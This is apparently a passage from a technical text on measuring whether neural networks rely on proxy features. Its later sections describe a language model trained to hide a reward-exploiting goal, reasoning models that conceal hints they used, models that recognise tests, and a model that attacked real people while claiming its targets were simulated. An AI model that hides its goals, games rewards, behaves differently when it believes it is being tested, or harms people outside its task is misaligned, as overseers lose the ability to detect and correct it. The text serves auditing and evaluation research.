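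Ordinary test data contain few conflicts, which are examples where the intended feature and the proxy indicate different labels. Suppose a task has two labels, and the intended feature indicates the correct one 99% of the time and the proxy 98%, with errors that are independent given the label. The two features then conflict in 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 2.96% of cases, or about 296 in a test set of 10,000. That is enough for one overall estimate, but finding the conflicts requires recording both features in all 10,000 examples. If the test set is split into ten subgroups, each has about 30 conflicts, and its estimate is uncertain by up to plus or minus 18 percentage points. If the proxy is wrong whenever the intended feature is, only about 100 conflicts remain in the whole test set. Testers therefore usually have to construct conflicts, for example by pasting an animal onto a new background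 or swapping two nouns in a sentence.

The next step is to compare the model with the best classifier. In this example, the intended feature is right in 198 of the 296 natural conflicts, so the best classifier always follows it. A model that follows the proxy in 75% of conflicts has a large shortcut bias, but this costs it little in ordinary use. If its choice doesn't depend on which feature is right, its accuracy is 98.25% instead of 99%. If the two reliabilities were reversed, the best classifier would always follow the proxy, and the same 75% would mean that the model relied on the proxy less than its training data justified. (For graded features, the reliance score of Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues allows the same comparison.)

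Nobody knows the best classifier for natural data. As a partial substitute, researchers can train a second network on data without the proxy. Its accuracy shows how much this kind of network can learn from the intended feature, and the best classifier must be at least as accurate.

The margin of 6 points accounts for the choice of cases but not for the randomness of training. Suppose five networks that started from different random weights follow the proxy in 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90% of conflicts. The average is again 75%, but its margin as an estimate for this way of training is about 14 points. Real networks also vary more in their accuracy on conflicts than in their overall accuracy. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues give a margin of 0.1 points for average accuracy and 2.4 points for the worst group. Hermann and Lampinen found that internal activity varies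 more from run to run in networks trained on hard features than in those trained on easy ones, so an experiment with a hard intended feature probably needs more runs.

The tester should also repeat the training with different amounts of data, because a proxy that dominates after 5,000 examples may lose its influence by 50,000. A more complex proxy may replace it, as the watermarks did in the experiment with coloured digits. If retraining is too expensive, the result applies only to the model tested.

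### What the other methods measure

| Method | What the tester does | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict cases | counts which feature the answers follow | a feature may be easier to see in the test than in training |
| Swapping or shuffling one feature | replaces its value with one from another example and measures the fall in accuracy | another feature may carry the same information |
| Worst-group accuracy | finds the combination of label and proxy with the lowest accuracy | the group may be hard for other reasons |
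| Attribution maps | marks the parts of an input that affect the output | two features may be in the same place |
| Probes | reads a feature from internal activity | the feature may not affect the output |
| Interventions on activations | changes the activity that encodes a feature and observes the output | the change may affect other features too |

Shuffling the proxy in the example above makes it conflict with the intended feature in about half the cases. The accuracy of the model that follows the proxy in 75% of conflicts would then fall from 98% to about 62%. Shuffling the intended feature instead would reduce its accuracy only to about 86%, which shows that the model relies more on the proxy.

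Shuffling a feature is safer than deleting it because the network has seen the new values before. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on two-part pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, then replaced that half with black. They point out that this may not remove the proxy completely. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network might treat the black half as a 1.

Researchers usually report accuracy on the worst group as their main result, but it can be low for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy, first with ordinary backgrounds and then with plain grey ones.

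| Training pictures | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned from these pictures that water goes with waterbirds. Yet it did almost as badly on ordinary backgrounds as the network trained with 95% matching backgrounds, perhaps because the scenery was unfamiliar. Both networks also gained about 20 points when the background was plain grey, so removing the background doesn't show whether a network relies on the background as a proxy or does badly because the scenery is unfamiliar. Comparing matching with mismatched backgrounds would, because unfamiliar scenery should hurt performance about equally on both, while reliance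 on the proxy hurts it only when bird and background don't match.

Lim and colleagues made attribution maps by calculating how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. These maps can help a tester find a proxy that nobody had listed. But they show only where the network is sensitive, and several features can occupy the same pixels. In the coloured digits, for example, shape and colour overlap, so a map that highlights the digit is consistent with reliance on either.

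### Represented but not used

A probe can show that a network represents a feature even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, *p* for the proxy and *c* for the intended feature, each +1 or −1. The layer outputs 3*p* + *c*, and the sign of that output is the network's answer. When the features conflict, the output is 2*p*, so the answer always follows the proxy. A probe on the same two numbers can still read *c* perfectly.

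When a tester intervenes on these numbers, reversing *p* always reverses the answer, while reversing *c* only changes the size of the output between 4 and 2. A tester who records only the answers would conclude that *c* has no effect, so it is better to record the output too. In a real network, the activity encoding one feature often overlaps with the activity encoding others, so it is harder to change only one.

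Kirichenko and colleagues found trained networks that resemble this example. Their pictures had a 0 or 1 at the top and an image from one of two harder classes, such as coats and dresses, at the bottom. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched pictures. Yet for two of the three datasets, a linear classifier fitted to the networks' internal activity identified the harder feature with high accuracy. For the third, which used cars and trucks, the classifier worked well only if at least 1% of the training pictures were mismatched. On Waterbirds, the network's output for a picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the formula.

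A probe can also succeed when training has added nothing. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, so the tester should run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because a network may encode a feature in a form that a linear decoder can't read.

### Retraining only the last layer

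If a network represents the intended feature but gives it too little weight, changing the last layer should be enough to correct its behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained in the usual way and replaced only the last layer, fitting the new one on a small dataset in which all combinations of label and proxy were equally common.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
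|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, words such as "no" and "never" are a proxy for contradiction. The improvements were similar to those from Group DRO, which trains the whole network and requires a group label for every training example. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, as expected if the proxies had helped on the training mix of groups.

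The result is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the retrained networks behaved much more as intended. It also shows that a network's reliance on a proxy can be due largely to its last layer, though this isn't always the case. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on altered pictures raised the share of answers based on shape from 21% to 34%, when tested on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Training the whole network on the same altered pictures raised it to 81%. Most of the preference for texture therefore seems to come from earlier layers.

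Several groups have built on the method. Kirichenko and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found ordinary training produces features about as good as those from specialised methods, including Group DRO. Qiu and colleagues (2023) avoided needing a balanced dataset by weighting held-out examples with a high loss more heavily. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also aims to work without group labels. But in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found with medical data that retrained networks were still susceptible to proxies, even though the method could improve accuracy on the worst group.

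### A blind audit of a language model

In a language model, the proxy may be a goal, and testers may not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents stating that reward models make 52 particular errors, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

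Marks and colleagues had to check whether the model had learned a general goal or 47 separate habits. Either would produce the same behaviour on the 47 errors used in training, so they tested the model on the remaining five, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It exploited these too. In another test, they showed it news articles, one of which described a new bias in reward models, and asked about a different article. The model often acted on the new bias in its answer, more often than when the article described a bias of another group, such as mathematicians. The same training without the invented documents produced much less of this behaviour, so what the model learned from them about reward models seems to have shaped its goal.

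Three of the four teams, none of which knew the goal or how the model had been trained, found it.

| Team | Access | How it found the goal | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and training data | looked at which internal features responded to a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights and training data | catalogued odd behaviours, then found a related internal feature | 31 |
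| 3 | responses and training data | got the model to reveal keywords, then searched the data for them | 10 |
| 4 | responses only | did not find it | over 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many components and shows which texts activate each one. Team 3 started the model's replies with text that looked like a private note, and the model continued the note, mentioning reward models and an invented Oxford study. The team was already planning to search for these terms when it found its first document through a fictional name that happened to recur in the data. Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy on average, but the team could not work out why.

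The three successful teams all reached the answer through the invented documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in one of the collections they received. The audit is therefore better evidence for the value of seeing the training data than for any particular way of examining a network. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler search by meaning could have replaced the fastest team's method. They also note that the task may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because the documents stated the errors explicitly. If a goal arises from many scattered examples, there may be no such document to find. The hours each team took can't be used to rank the methods, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

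Later projects give auditors more models to practise on. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) releases a public version of the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation. Anthropic has also run a blind audit with three models that it had trained to sabotage its work but not to hide the sabotage.

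### Whether models mention the hints they use

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a tester could read these steps to see which feature a model used. To test whether the steps are a reliable guide, researchers plant a cue and check whether the model mentions it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a sometimes incorrect hint about the answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged using it. The Decoder reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For potentially harmful prompts, the rates were 20% and 29%.

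A tester can check whether a model used a hint by asking the same question with and without it and seeing whether the answer changes. Some changes happen by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 60 questions, and would have done so on 5 of them without the hint. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of the 60 cases, the mention rate is 25%, but the rate among the switches that the hint caused could be 15 out of 55, or 27%. The correction is small here but would be large if the hint rarely worked. If a model always ignores hints, the tester can't measure this rate at all.

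How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This seems to contradict the lower rate Chen and colleagues found for harmful prompts, though the two studies may use different definitions of "harmful". Because the rate for a single model can range from under 2% to almost 95%, a model's failure to mention a cue is weak evidence that it did not use the cue.

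The written steps can also be misleading when the prompt contains no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for contradictory answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with different reasons each time. At least one of those explanations can't be what determined the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but still gave some unfaithful explanations.

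A tester can also intervene on the model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a mistake in a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step. These interventions resemble those on internal activity but are easier to carry out because the tester can read the text they change.

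### Proxies nobody listed and features that never separate

Conflict tests, shuffling and probes cover only the features that the tester has listed. The tester can partly check whether the list is complete by shuffling all the listed features at once. If the model uses nothing else, its accuracy should fall to chance. If there are two equally common labels and the model still gets 70% right, it must be using at least one unlisted feature, though the check doesn't identify which. The check also requires changing every listed feature without disturbing the rest of the input, which is rarely possible with natural text or photographs.

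People may never be able to build a test that distinguishes some features, such as goals that lead to different behaviour only once a system has great power. Behaviour in tests then can't show which goal the system has. Training data and internal activity may still provide evidence, but an auditor can't check their interpretation of it with a test in which the goals conflict.

### Models that recognise tests

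A model can also use signs that a situation is a test as a feature. It could follow the intended feature when it detects these signs and the proxy when it does not. It would then pass a conflict test with any number of cases, as long as every case looked like a test.

Suppose a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test in 180 of 200 cases. Even if the model behaved well in all of the other 20, its true rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't mention a test could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model might also have recognised some of those 20 cases as tests without writing it down. Testers may find such recognition harder to spot in future, because several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

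Current models recognise tests, but this need not change what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that takes this into account. An investigator examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 during the company's audits. In 43% of transcripts, this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

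A tester could estimate the effect by running the same task with more and fewer signs of a test and comparing the rates of bad behaviour. This is a shuffling experiment in which the appearance of a test is the feature. The experiment is difficult because a model may use signs the tester hasn't noticed, and because making a task more realistic often changes the task as well.

A model can also wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm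 real people. The model could evidently recognise the harm, but this did not reliably stop it from attacking, much as a network may represent a feature without using it.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because it is reassuring only if the model would have behaved the same way without any signs of a test.
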